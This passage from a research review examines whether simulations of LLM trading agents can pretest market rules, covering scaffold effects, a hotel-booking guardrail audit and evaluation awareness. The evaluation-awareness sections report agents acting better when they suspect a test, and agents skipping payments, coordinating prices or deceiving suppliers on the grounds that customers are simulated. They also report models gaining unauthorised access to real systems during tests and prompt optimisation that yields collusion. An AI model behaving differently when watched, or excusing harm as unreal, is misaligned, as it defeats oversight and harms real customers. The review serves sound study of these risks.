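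Removing text messages, so that the agents could exchange only numbers, also changed the split for some models. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42 to 51 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's results shifted in the seller's favour. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, showed no detectable change. The total gain was much steadier, at 95 percent of the possible surplus with messages and 93 percent without them. In Fish and colleagues' auction, efficiency could not change because both bidders valued the item equally, but the seller's revenue changed a great deal. Instructions may therefore be a bigger problem for a designer who wants to know who gains from a rule than for one who cares only about the total gain.

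More capable models seem to need less help from the wording when one strategy is clearly best. Zhu and colleagues tried different explanations of the same auction and school-choice rules on their four older models. Laying out the possible outcomes roughly halved the agents' errors, and briefly explaining why honest ranking is safe cut the average error in school rankings from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. Prompts to plan ahead or to think about rivals made the agents do worse overall. More capable models made few errors for better explanations to correct, as with the clock auction. Pricing has no clearly best strategy, which may be why wording still affected GPT-5's prices.

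None of these wording experiments includes a model from the second half of 2026. Simulations may also exaggerate how much instructions matter, since bargaining instructions had only a weak effect in Project Deal and Project Swap, two markets with real goods.

### How a scaffold can act as a hidden rule

The software around a model can determine everything Chupilkin counts as part of an institution, including who can contact whom and what becomes public. A designer who changes the software may therefore change the rule without meaning to.

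An agent can be shut out of a simulated market because it gets the message format wrong. In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 models run competing shops that bid for stock and resold it. Bids had to follow an exact format, and invalid ones won nothing. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, never produced a valid bid in ten runs and so earned nothing. The format was in effect an entry requirement unrelated to trading skill. Other researchers handled such errors differently. Fish and colleagues let an agent retry up to ten times, whereas Chupilkin's software counted an unreadable reply as a decision not to trade.

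Search software determines which sellers compete for a customer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, longer lists of search results and fast replies affected what customers bought. In *Market-Bench*, each shop wrote an advertising slogan, and the software favoured shops whose slogans matched a hidden description of the customer. A shop could not sell to customers who never saw it, even if it had the lowest price. All 20 models' slogans matched about equally well, so slogan matching probably had little influence on the ranking. If the software had been more sensitive to small differences, the same shops could have earned very different profits.

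Memory can determine whether an agent finds a good price. When Fish and colleagues made GPT-4 the only seller in a market, it settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs if it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 if the software erased them after every period.

The data that agents can access affects prices, much as a disclosure rule would. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two sellers less access to its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22 to 7 percent above the competitive level. A designer whose test agents all have full price histories could therefore overestimate collusion in a market where some sellers lack them.

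Tools and planning steps help some agents much more than others. In *PieArena* (2026), software that kept track of a negotiation improved the results of 3 out of 12 models, and adding a planning step raised the number to 6. Most of the others were already strong negotiators, such as GPT-5.2. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), changing only the reasoning template moved an agent's market share between 2.4 and 6.1 percent. *Mingbird* (2026) describes two studies showing that scaffolds, the software around a model, also matter outside markets. In one, which compared three scaffolds on general assistant tasks, the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points. In the other, the ranking of models reversed from one scaffold to another.

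Turn order had almost no effect in Liang and Xu's negotiations, where buyers received 54 percent of the surplus when they made the first offer and 53 percent when they didn't. It may have mattered more in Struski and colleagues' double auction, where GPT-5.4 agents conceded heavily once the other side had opened. A designer can't assume from one market that turn order will be harmless in another.

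A platform usually controls the message format, the search function and the order of turns. It can use the same software in the test as in the market, and should treat any later change to that software as a rule change. Traders control their agents' memory, tools and instructions, so the designer has to guess them.

### Two guardrails that seemed to work

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, audited their own simulation of hotel bookings and found that much of a promising result came from the scaffold. A guest's agent and a hotel's agent talk for two rounds, and then the hotel's agent makes an offer. The guest has hidden values for features such as breakfast, a view and late checkout. Zhu and Chang used the simulation to test whether a booking platform would benefit from two guardrails. An information rule blocks questions and answers about the guest's budget, urgency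 and alternatives. A conduct rule stops hotels from making inessential extras compulsory.

They measured welfare, the value of the booking to the guest minus both its cost to the hotel and the value of the guest's best alternative. Suppose a room costs the hotel 60 and is worth 100 to a guest who has no alternative, while breakfast costs 15 and is worth 5. Booking the room alone creates welfare of 40, whatever the price. With a compulsory breakfast, welfare falls to 105 − 75 = 30. If the guest turns down the package, welfare is zero.

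In the first version of the test, the two guardrails together seemed to raise welfare substantially with all three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. But the hotels with guardrails also used a different offer form. It had separate fields for a basic room and optional extras, and a program chose the best combination for the guest. The agent of a hotel without guardrails could offer only one package at one price, which the guest had to accept or reject.

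In the example above, a hotel that asks 110 for the room with breakfast loses the guest, who would pay at most 105. The same hotel could sell the room alone for 90 if its form let it price breakfast separately. In the first version, the resulting gain of 40 would be counted as an effect of the guardrails, although a hotel without guardrails might have offered the same choice on the same form.

Zhu and Chang then repeated the test with the same offer form and buying procedure for everyone. The table shows how both guardrails affected average welfare for 30 simulated guests.

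| Model size (parameters) | First version | Same form and procedure | 95% interval for the corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to +23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to +56.6 |

The gain almost disappeared with the smallest model and became a loss with the middle one. Most of it remained with the largest model, but the interval includes zero. About three quarters of this remaining gain came from completing more bookings, which rose from 77 to 90 percent of negotiations, rather than from better bookings.

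In the first version, the form changed together with the rule, so the comparison measured the form's full effect along with the rule's. Requiring every hotel to use the same clumsy form might have done little harm, since shared errors cancel out in a comparison.

### The same negotiation, repeated

Each guest had negotiated only once under each rule, so luck could have influenced the results. Zhu and Chang picked the four guests who had seemed to benefit most from the guardrails with the largest model, then repeated their negotiations three times with guardrails and three times without. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. One guest's gain of 191 became a loss of 68.3, and another's gain of 270 fell to zero.

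Some decline was likely, because selecting the largest gains also tends to select the luckiest negotiations. The amount of variation between identical negotiations is more surprising. Repeating the same negotiation under the same rule accounted for 49.9 percent of the variation in welfare among these four guests, whereas the guardrails' average effect accounted for 4.9 percent. This was despite the researchers setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to a low 0.2. The researchers chose these four guests for their extreme results, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole simulation.

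Lee found large differences between runs with identical settings, using models on sale in September 2026. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When all four used the same inexpensive DeepSeek model, half of the 20 runs ended with prices between 1.21 and 1.43, and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2. The average price, 1.51, lies in neither range, so a designer who reported only the average would not be describing any of the runs.

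Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten on consecutive days. One experiment compared markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers to markets with only Gemini or only GPT sellers. On a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits, mixing the models appeared to reduce collusion by 0.30 on the first day and increase it by 0.43 on the second. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, so one contradiction of this size could be due to chance, but a provider may also have changed its model overnight. Longer runs would probably not have helped, since profits varied far more between runs than within them. The number of runs a designer needs depends on this variation, so a designer can't choose it sensibly without first looking at some repeated runs.

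### Did the hotels' agents pursue profit?

The case for guardrails assumes that hotels will exploit guests if they can. Zhu and Chang tested this assumption by giving the hotel's agent three sets of instructions. An agent told to be compliant earned an average profit of 25.8, and one told to be self-interested earned 57.5. An agent pressed harder to make a profit earned only 33.8. It asked roughly five times as many questions that could reveal how much the guest would pay, but didn't turn the answers into profit. The test covered just three guests, with two negotiations for each instruction, so it doesn't show that pressure generally backfires. But it also doesn't establish that the simulated hotels sought profit in the way the guardrails were meant to restrain.

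The researchers then replaced the hotel's agent with simple programs whose behaviour they knew exactly. One always made the most profitable offer. Without guardrails, it took the guest's entire gain but chose the combination of features that created the most total welfare, because a larger total left more for it to take. Adding the guardrails raised guests' gains by 44.0 on average but reduced hotels' gains by 68.5, so total welfare fell by 24.5.

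A second program forced guests to take up to two extras that cost more than they were worth. The guardrails again gave guests 44.0 more, but hotels lost only 25.3, so total welfare rose by 18.7. A platform that measured only the guests' gains would see the same benefit in both cases. It might reasonably want to help guests even if hotels lose more, but it should know when it is doing so.

### Four checks

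*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test contains and measures what its conclusion is about. To draw a conclusion about how guardrails restrain profit-seeking hotels, a study needs hotels that seek profit and a comparison in which only the guardrails change. Zhu and Chang drew four checks from the lessons of their audit and applied them to their own work.

| Check | What must hold | Verdict on the hotel test |
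|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Agents respond to their stated goals as predicted | Inconclusive |
| Isolation | Only the rule differs between the groups | First version invalid, corrected version passes |
| Stability | The effect stands out from the differences between repeated runs | Inconclusive |
| Complete accounting | The report covers completed deals, each side's gains and total welfare | Passes |

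They draw no conclusion about whether the guardrails work, and their simulation could not have settled the question for a real platform. It used small models from one family, with the same model playing guest and hotel. Of the 60 synthetic guests in the full set, 43 had alternatives with negative value to them, so they would accept almost any booking. Hotels also had little chance to exploit private information in two rounds of questions, which left little exploitation for an information rule to prevent.

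Agents in other experiments have come closer to passing the incentive check. Before studying collusion, Keppo and colleagues confirmed that their agents could find both the monopoly and competitive prices to within 5 percent. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no competitor.

The cheapest GPT model in Lee's experiment would probably fail. Its agents' plans contained no profit calculations and relied on staying close to rivals' prices. When all four sellers used it, the average price drifted to 2.62. Customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged, yet the sellers earned less than they would have in a competitive market. Complete accounting matters because an observer who looked only at these profits might think that competition was fierce.

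The isolation check is hard to apply when the rule is itself a format. A clock auction and a sealed-bid auction, for example, differ mainly in how bidders submit their decisions. When a change of scaffold is unavoidable, Zhu and Chang recommend that researchers describe it as part of what they are testing. If the booking platform planned to introduce the form with optional extras together with the guardrails, the first version would be a fair but noisy test of the whole package, though the full effect could not be credited to the guardrails alone.

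### Instructions that outsiders can't read

A test can pass all four checks and still rely on instructions that few traders will use. Firms have reasons to keep their instructions secret. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice not to publish anything about pricing algorithms or tools, because regulators could see this as a way of communicating with competitors.

Instructions also vary with the people who write them. Liang and Xu describe a competition with 286 prompt writers, whose agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, and report that prompt strategy was a central influence on the results. They also cite Imas and colleagues, who had different people write prompts for the same model. The differences between these people carried over to their agents' results and grew larger.

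Commercial scaffolds may differ just as much. Liang and Xu note that companies surround their purchasing agents with cost databases, approval steps and human sign-off, which they left out to observe the models' own behaviour. Without these safeguards, the weakest models in their study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. Automatic profit checks would stop such deals, so the test overstates the danger for firms that have them.

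A designer has to estimate an average over instructions and surrounding software without knowing how common each one is. Suppose half the firms in Fish and colleagues' pricing game used each of the two instruction wordings, and firms met at random. A test in which both firms used the profitability wording would represent only a quarter of the markets. In half of the markets, the two firms would have different instructions. Fish and colleagues tested such pairs and found that the agent with the profitability wording charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and earned less than its rival.

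Trying more versions helps, but rare ones are easy to miss. If 1 percent of firms gave their agents an instruction that led to destructive price cuts, a random sample of 50 firms would have about a 60 percent chance of including none of them. A designer usually can't draw a random sample anyway, because firms choose whether to share their instructions, and those with something to hide are the least likely to share. A platform could require every firm to submit its agent for confidential testing before it trades. But a firm could rewrite the instructions the next day without anyone outside the firm hearing about it, whereas people would hear about the release of a new model.

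## What happens when the agents suspect that the market is a test?

Two copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and scaffold can act differently if one believes the market is real and the other doesn't. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. An agent in a simulated market may notice that it isn't spending real money.

### Asking the model

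According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use was *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham and colleagues. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

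Li and colleagues updated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The researchers also searched a list of 20 questions for the combination that worked best with each model. Compared with that combination, Needham and colleagues' fixed set lowered a model's score by up to 0.08. A designer who borrows questions that worked on one model may therefore underestimate how well another can recognise a test.

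Asking a model whether it is being tested can also make it suspect a test. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, and the ranking doesn't change if the question makes them all seem equally more test-like. But AUROC can't correct for a model that hides what it has recognised, and Li and colleagues know of no study that has checked whether models do this. They treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one otherwise. Even an agent that identifies a simulated market when asked afterwards may never have considered the question while trading.

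### Reading its reasoning and its internal activity

Researchers can avoid planting suspicion by searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this misses any awareness that the agent doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised a test 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 recognised one 45.5 percent of the time. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 percent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent with Opus 4.6. A designer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen sharply.

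Researchers can look for test awareness with a *linear probe*, a simple formula, fitted to examples, that turns the numbers a model computes while processing text into a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But exam questions differ from ordinary requests in many ways, so a probe may detect the style of an exam question even if the model has drawn no conclusion from it.

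Donnelly and colleagues built a model to check this. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a task for a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. Because the symbol marked when the model had recognised a test, they could use it to check the readings of ten probes and two newer kinds of tool that translate internal activity into words. None of these methods reliably identified the marked answers. The experiment is less informative about agents at work, because the model rarely added the symbol in two tests of agents. Even when the prompt included a statement that the task was an evaluation, the model added it in only 6.3 percent of cases in one test and 0.4 percent in the other.

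Anthropic also looks for signs of awareness in a model's internals. For its system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, so an outsider can't tell whether awareness made the model more or less honest. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

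### Changing a single cue

The most direct way to test whether awareness matters is to change a cue and compare the agent's behaviour. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with the line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 percent.

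peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task. The line also does more than reveal a test. It hints that someone will judge the agent's conduct, which could discourage cheating by itself. On the other hand, some agents may have suspected a test even without the line, in which case the experiment understates the effect of awareness.

Experiments on other models have had mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. In a third, both the size and the direction of the effect varied between models. A designer therefore has to measure this effect for the models in their own market.

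### Fable 5.2 runs a vending machine

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Andon Labs soon had it run a vending machine for a simulated year. According to 新智元's account of Andon Labs' post, the agent recognised the simulation and recalled the paper about it. It wrote that each product had a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had described the original simulation in February 2025, early enough to end up in the model's training data.

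The agent then treated ordinary business problems as parts of an exam, suspecting that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It also doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It was partly right, because Andon Labs builds such problems into Vending-Bench 2 and publishes a list of them.

Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. It also negotiated poorly and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon earned $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution, and 新智元 adds that the agent had trouble keeping track of things.

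Fable 5.2's profit alone would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol earned almost the same amount, $9,619, and Opus 5.5 earned less. To find out how much the suspicion lowered that profit, Andon Labs would have to run Fable 5.2 in a version of the simulation that it didn't recognise.

### Knowing the test and suspecting one

Fable 5.2 both suspected a test and knew how this one worked, but an agent can do either without the other. It may suspect that a market it has never read about is a test because the prices are too round or every customer writes in the same style. It can also know the answers without suspecting a test. For example, in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the security company Endor Labs describes a test of coding agents from which it removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from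 its training.

Knowing how a simulated market works can help an agent in ways that merely suspecting a test can't. Suppose an agent remembers that sales in a simulated shop follow a constant elasticity of 3, so that a 1 percent price increase reduces sales by about 3 percent. Then the most profitable price is always 1.5 times the cost, or $2.25 for a drink that costs $1.50. An agent in a real shop would have to find a good price by trial and error.

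What agents know about a test market spoils a pretest only if that knowledge wouldn't carry over to the real market. Hoshino and colleagues' agents sometimes recognised the matching rule they faced, but deployed copies would recognise it too. Knowing the demand formula of a simulated shop is a problem because the formula doesn't carry over to a real shop. A designer should therefore worry much more about what agents know of the simulation than about what they know of the rule.

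### Better conduct, harsher play or excess caution

Awareness of being tested can distort behaviour in at least three ways. First, an agent may behave better than it would in deployment, as Fable 5.2 seems to have done in peralice's experiment. A pretest would then underestimate collusion and fraud. Test awareness could also partly explain why Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels in its September games, since Anthropic's readings linked awareness to a choice in 36 percent of that model's audit transcripts. But those audits weren't market games, and Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 still deceived suppliers.

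Other agents behave more harshly because nobody seems to get hurt. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 avoided refunds and coordinated prices in February 2026. Researchers at Andon Labs thought the model had probably realised it was in a simulation, and that this probably contributed to its behaviour. The evidence is more explicit for Fable 5, which considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs found that the model often justified misconduct this way.

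Such a justification doesn't prove that the agent would behave well with real customers. It might have pursued the extra profit anyway and used the justification as an excuse. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to get it to, so it didn't treat everything as permissible just because it knew the victims were simulated.

Fable 5.2's timid trading was a third kind of distortion, and it could mislead a designer who looks only for misconduct. An agent that orders little and distrusts everyone breaks no rules, but it captures less of the possible surplus than it would if it believed its suppliers were real.

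### How awareness can hide a difference between rules

Suppose unaware agents collude in 40 percent of runs under rule A and 10 percent under rule B. Aware agents are on their best behaviour and collude in 5 percent of runs under both. If the agents are aware in 80 percent of runs, the observed rates are

Rule A: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent

Rule B: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percent

The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 6. Rule B still looks better, but a designer might decide that 6 points don't justify its cost. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test, the designer would need roughly 350 runs per rule, compared with roughly 30 for the 30-point gap.

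In general, if *a* is the share of runs with aware agents,

observed gap = (1 − *a*) × gap among unaware agents + *a* × gap among aware agents

If awareness lowers the collusion rate under both rules by the same number of points, the gap between them stays the same. But an equal drop can't exceed 10 points here, because the rate under B can't fall further than that. If awareness instead halved both rates, it would also halve the gap.

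Suspicion can also make one rule look better than another when both work equally well. Suppose that, under either rule, agents collude in 40 percent of runs if they don't suspect a test and in 5 percent if they do. Rule A is a familiar posted-price market that makes 20 percent of agents suspicious, while rule B is an unfamiliar auction that makes 80 percent suspicious. The observed collusion rates are then 33 percent under A and 12 percent under B. The designer would credit the auction with the 21-point reduction, which comes entirely from more agents suspecting a test.

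Discarding the runs in which agents mention a test helps only a little if many aware agents keep quiet. If half of the aware agents in the first example mention their suspicion, the designer discards 40 of every 100 runs and keeps 60, of which 40 still have aware agents. The rates in the remaining runs are 16.7 percent under A and 6.7 percent under B, a gap of 10 points instead of 30. Discarding runs can also introduce a bias. Fable 5.2 became suspicious when a supplier failed, so removing suspicious runs would tend to remove the markets in which suppliers failed.

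The other two distortions could skew different comparisons. An agent that thinks its money is fake has less reason to fear a fine, so a rule that relies on fines may look weaker than it is. An agent that places only small orders will hardly respond to a rule about bulk discounts.

A designer can check whether suspicion affects the comparison between rules A and B by running each rule with and without a line telling the agents that the market is a test. If the line lowers collusion by the same number of points under both rules, the comparison is fairly safe, at least from the kind of awareness that the line induces. If the difference in collusion between the rules changes, awareness affects the comparison, but the designer still doesn't know how large the difference would be without any suspicion.

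### Making a test harder to recognise

Obvious cues are easy to remove. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt includes the line "Your performance will be evaluated after a year", and Chupilkin's instructions described an experimental market. Rewriting such lines may help with some models more than others. On one set of professional tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to judge whether it was being tested by how realistic the task was, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often relied on explicit signs of an evaluation.

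Adding realistic detail can make agents more suspicious. Andon Labs added the problems with suppliers and customers after its experience with real vending machines, and some of these problems made Fable 5.2 suspicious. Real businesses have the same problems, but a simulation that packs many of them into one year may look staged. A designer with records from a similar market can roughly match how often problems occur there.

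Keeping a test unpublished stops agents from knowing about it in advance, but they may still suspect that they are being tested. The protection also ends once a description or transcript gets into a model's training data. Secrecy prevents other researchers from checking the work, and Vaccaro's proposal that researchers publish their plans before collecting data makes it harder to maintain. One compromise is to publish the general design but keep the products, numbers and wording private and change them for each round of tests. Fable 5.2 would still have recognised the structure of Vending-Bench, but an agent that had memorised particular prices would gain nothing from them.

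Another approach is to build tests from records of real use. Li and colleagues examined a method in which researchers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The earlier messages are real, but they carry the style of the model that wrote them. Every model that served as a judge rated real work sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than sessions by other models. The difference persisted even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. The larger problem for a market designer is that a new rule has no records of real use. Records from the old rule can supply realistic opening messages, but they can't show how sellers would respond to the new one.

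Developers could instead train models to act the same way whether or not they suspect a test. In its constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic asks for this and calls it prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real". The change from 34 to 7 percent in peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 doesn't yet do this consistently. Researchers can also adjust an open-weight model's internal activity to make it act as if it were in real use, but they can't do this with a firm's closed model.

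A live pilot removes the simulation, but real customers may provide very little data. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and compete to make money from real customers. In December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales between them, ten had made none, and all had lost money. A designer couldn't detect even a large difference between two rules from so few sales. The agents also might not believe that the customers were real.

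### A real market mistaken for a test

Models often mistake real work for a test, at least when asked whether it is one. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged transcripts of real coding sessions, and about half of their answers called the session an evaluation. Unprompted suspicion is less common. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-27B answered messages from a collection of real chats, and in 9.5 percent of cases its reasoning mentioned that someone might be evaluating it. Some of those suspicions may have been correct, because the collection includes messages from anonymous users trying to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

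A deployed shopping agent that made this mistake could do real damage. If it reasoned as Fable 5 did, it might withhold money from a customer it believed was simulated. If it reasoned as Fable 5.2 did, it might refuse a good offer from an honest supplier.

The closest documented case comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These models were misinformed, whereas an agent in a market would have to mistake the real market for a test by itself. Still, the incidents show that aggressive actions in a supposed simulation can affect real people.

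False suspicion also changes what a pretest should try to predict. In the earlier example, unaware agents had collusion rates of 40 percent under rule A and 10 percent under rule B. If 20 percent of the agents in the real market wrongly think it is a test, collusion there is 33 percent under A and 9 percent under B. The designer needs to predict this 24-point gap, not the 30-point gap among unaware agents or the 6-point gap in the test. The test would give the right answer if agents were equally suspicious in the test and the market, and suspicion had the same effect in both.

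A platform could try to prevent such mistakes by giving agents proof that its market is real, such as a digital signature from a bank. But agents would then recognise every test by the missing signature. If the designer had the bank sign the tests too, the signature would no longer prove that a market is real.

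## Will the mix of agents differ from the test, and will the rule itself change them?

The case for pretesting depends on the test having the same mix of agents as the market, and on that mix staying the same once the rule applies. Even if no agent realises it is being tested, the designer can get the mix wrong from the start, and the rule can then give people reasons to change it.

### Why copies make the same choice

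A hundred copies of one model are closer to a single buyer whose decision counts a hundred times than to a hundred human buyers with different habits. As Anthropic points out, agents differ only in their model, their scaffold and their context (the text they have received so far), so agents that share all three tend to act alike even when they have many options. For example, 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", though they could have picked almost any string of characters. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

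Whether agents act independently matters most when they share a limited resource. Suppose a warehouse can handle 40 orders an hour, and each of 100 shopping agents places an order in 30 percent of hours. If they decide independently, the warehouse gets about 30 orders an hour and exceeds its limit in about 1 percent of hours. If they are copies reacting to the same price signal, all 100 order in the same hours, and the warehouse exceeds its limit in 30 percent of hours. Average demand is the same in both cases, so a designer who recorded only the average would miss the problem.

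In one extreme case, Anthropic's overloaded job queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A more varied population might have included agents that waited their turn, in which case a test with copies would exaggerate the need for a limit on requests. But variety might not have helped much, because a few agents that each send 30 requests a second, or 108,000 an hour, could crowd out many that wait.

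Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and come from different companies. But models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three equally accurate forecasters reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

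Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Models may all miss a question simply because it is hard. Similar forecasting errors don't prove that models will bid alike, so a market designer would have to measure agreement in the decisions the rule affects.

### Mixed markets are not averages of one-model markets

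Lee's pricing experiment shows that a test with a single model can exaggerate or hide a failure. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05, but Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, which was so high that each seller earned less than half of what it would have under competition. When two of the four sellers used Claude or DeepSeek instead, prices ended far above the monopoly level in only 1 of 40 runs.

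A test with only DeepSeek sellers would have missed a problem. The average price was 1.51 in that case, but it rose to 1.82 when two of the four sellers used Gemini. The Gemini sellers started with high prices and mostly stopped adjusting them after about 30 periods, and the DeepSeek sellers settled at slightly lower prices.

Averaging the results of one-model tests doesn't predict the price in a mixed market either. Average prices in the four one-model markets were 2.29, 1.91, 1.51 and 2.62, for an overall average of 2.08, slightly above the monopoly price. When each of the four sellers used a different model, the average price was 1.41, close to the competitive level. In one of Lee's tests, this fully mixed market was significantly less collusive than the one-model markets, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The effects of individual pairings were not significant after such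 a correction, so they are only suggestive.

### More agents and longer runs

The number of sellers matters as well as the mix. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two patient sellers charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, three charged 36 percent more, four charged 11 percent more and five charged only 3 percent more. A designer who tested a three-seller market might ban something that would do little harm among five sellers. Some rivals may not be language models. When a language model competed with an older pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error, prices were only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level.

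Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a much larger economy, with 100 agents in a model of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and ran some of the 762 businesses. Switching the model behind all the agents from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 22.9 percent and more than doubled the failure rate of economic actions. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, though that comparison used only six matched pairs of runs per condition.

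All 100 agents in the town used the same model in any given run, so they varied little. The researchers dropped their plan to vary the number of agents, so the study doesn't show the effect of size alone. It does show that the length of a run can change the conclusion. The correlation between agents' initial and final wealth ranks was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26, although only one run lasted 26 weeks. A designer who tested a tax for two weeks could easily conclude that agents' wealth ranks never change.

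*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes far larger simulations, including one with over 10,000 agents and another, OASIS, that supports up to a million. To reach that size, OASIS leaves some agents inactive at any time and doesn't call a language model for every action. A designer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between simulating more agents and simulating each one more faithfully.

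### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's behaviour under one policy is a poor guide to their behaviour under another, because they adjust their decisions to the policy. For example, past data seemed to show that higher inflation went with lower unemployment. But a government that raised inflation to create jobs might not succeed, because workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices.

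A pretest avoids the simplest version of this mistake because it shows how agents behave under the new rule, so researchers don't have to extrapolate from behaviour under the old one. Horton and colleagues see a related advantage in language models, which can reason about a changed environment, whereas agents in older simulations followed fixed behavioural rules.

However, agents that can reason about a change don't always respond to it. When Regmi and colleagues increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly moved and the simulated owners changed only about 0.3 percent of menu prices. Agents also kept inviting one another to talk after receiving the same error message thousands of times. In a real market, an owner would probably notice the crowds and tell the agent to raise prices. The pretest includes the agents but not the people and companies behind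 them, who can respond in at least four ways.

**Principals can rewrite their agents' instructions.** *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) simulated this with two competing sellers. After each round of markets, another language model read the records and revised the sellers' shared instructions to improve their strategy. Total profit did not change significantly over three revisions, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of a monopolist's. The revised instructions included advice to keep price differences stable and avoid ties, and they also worked in new markets with different demand. A pretest with the original instructions would have missed this change. But real competitors would revise their instructions separately, and a firm seeking only its own profit might find a way to undercut its rival instead.

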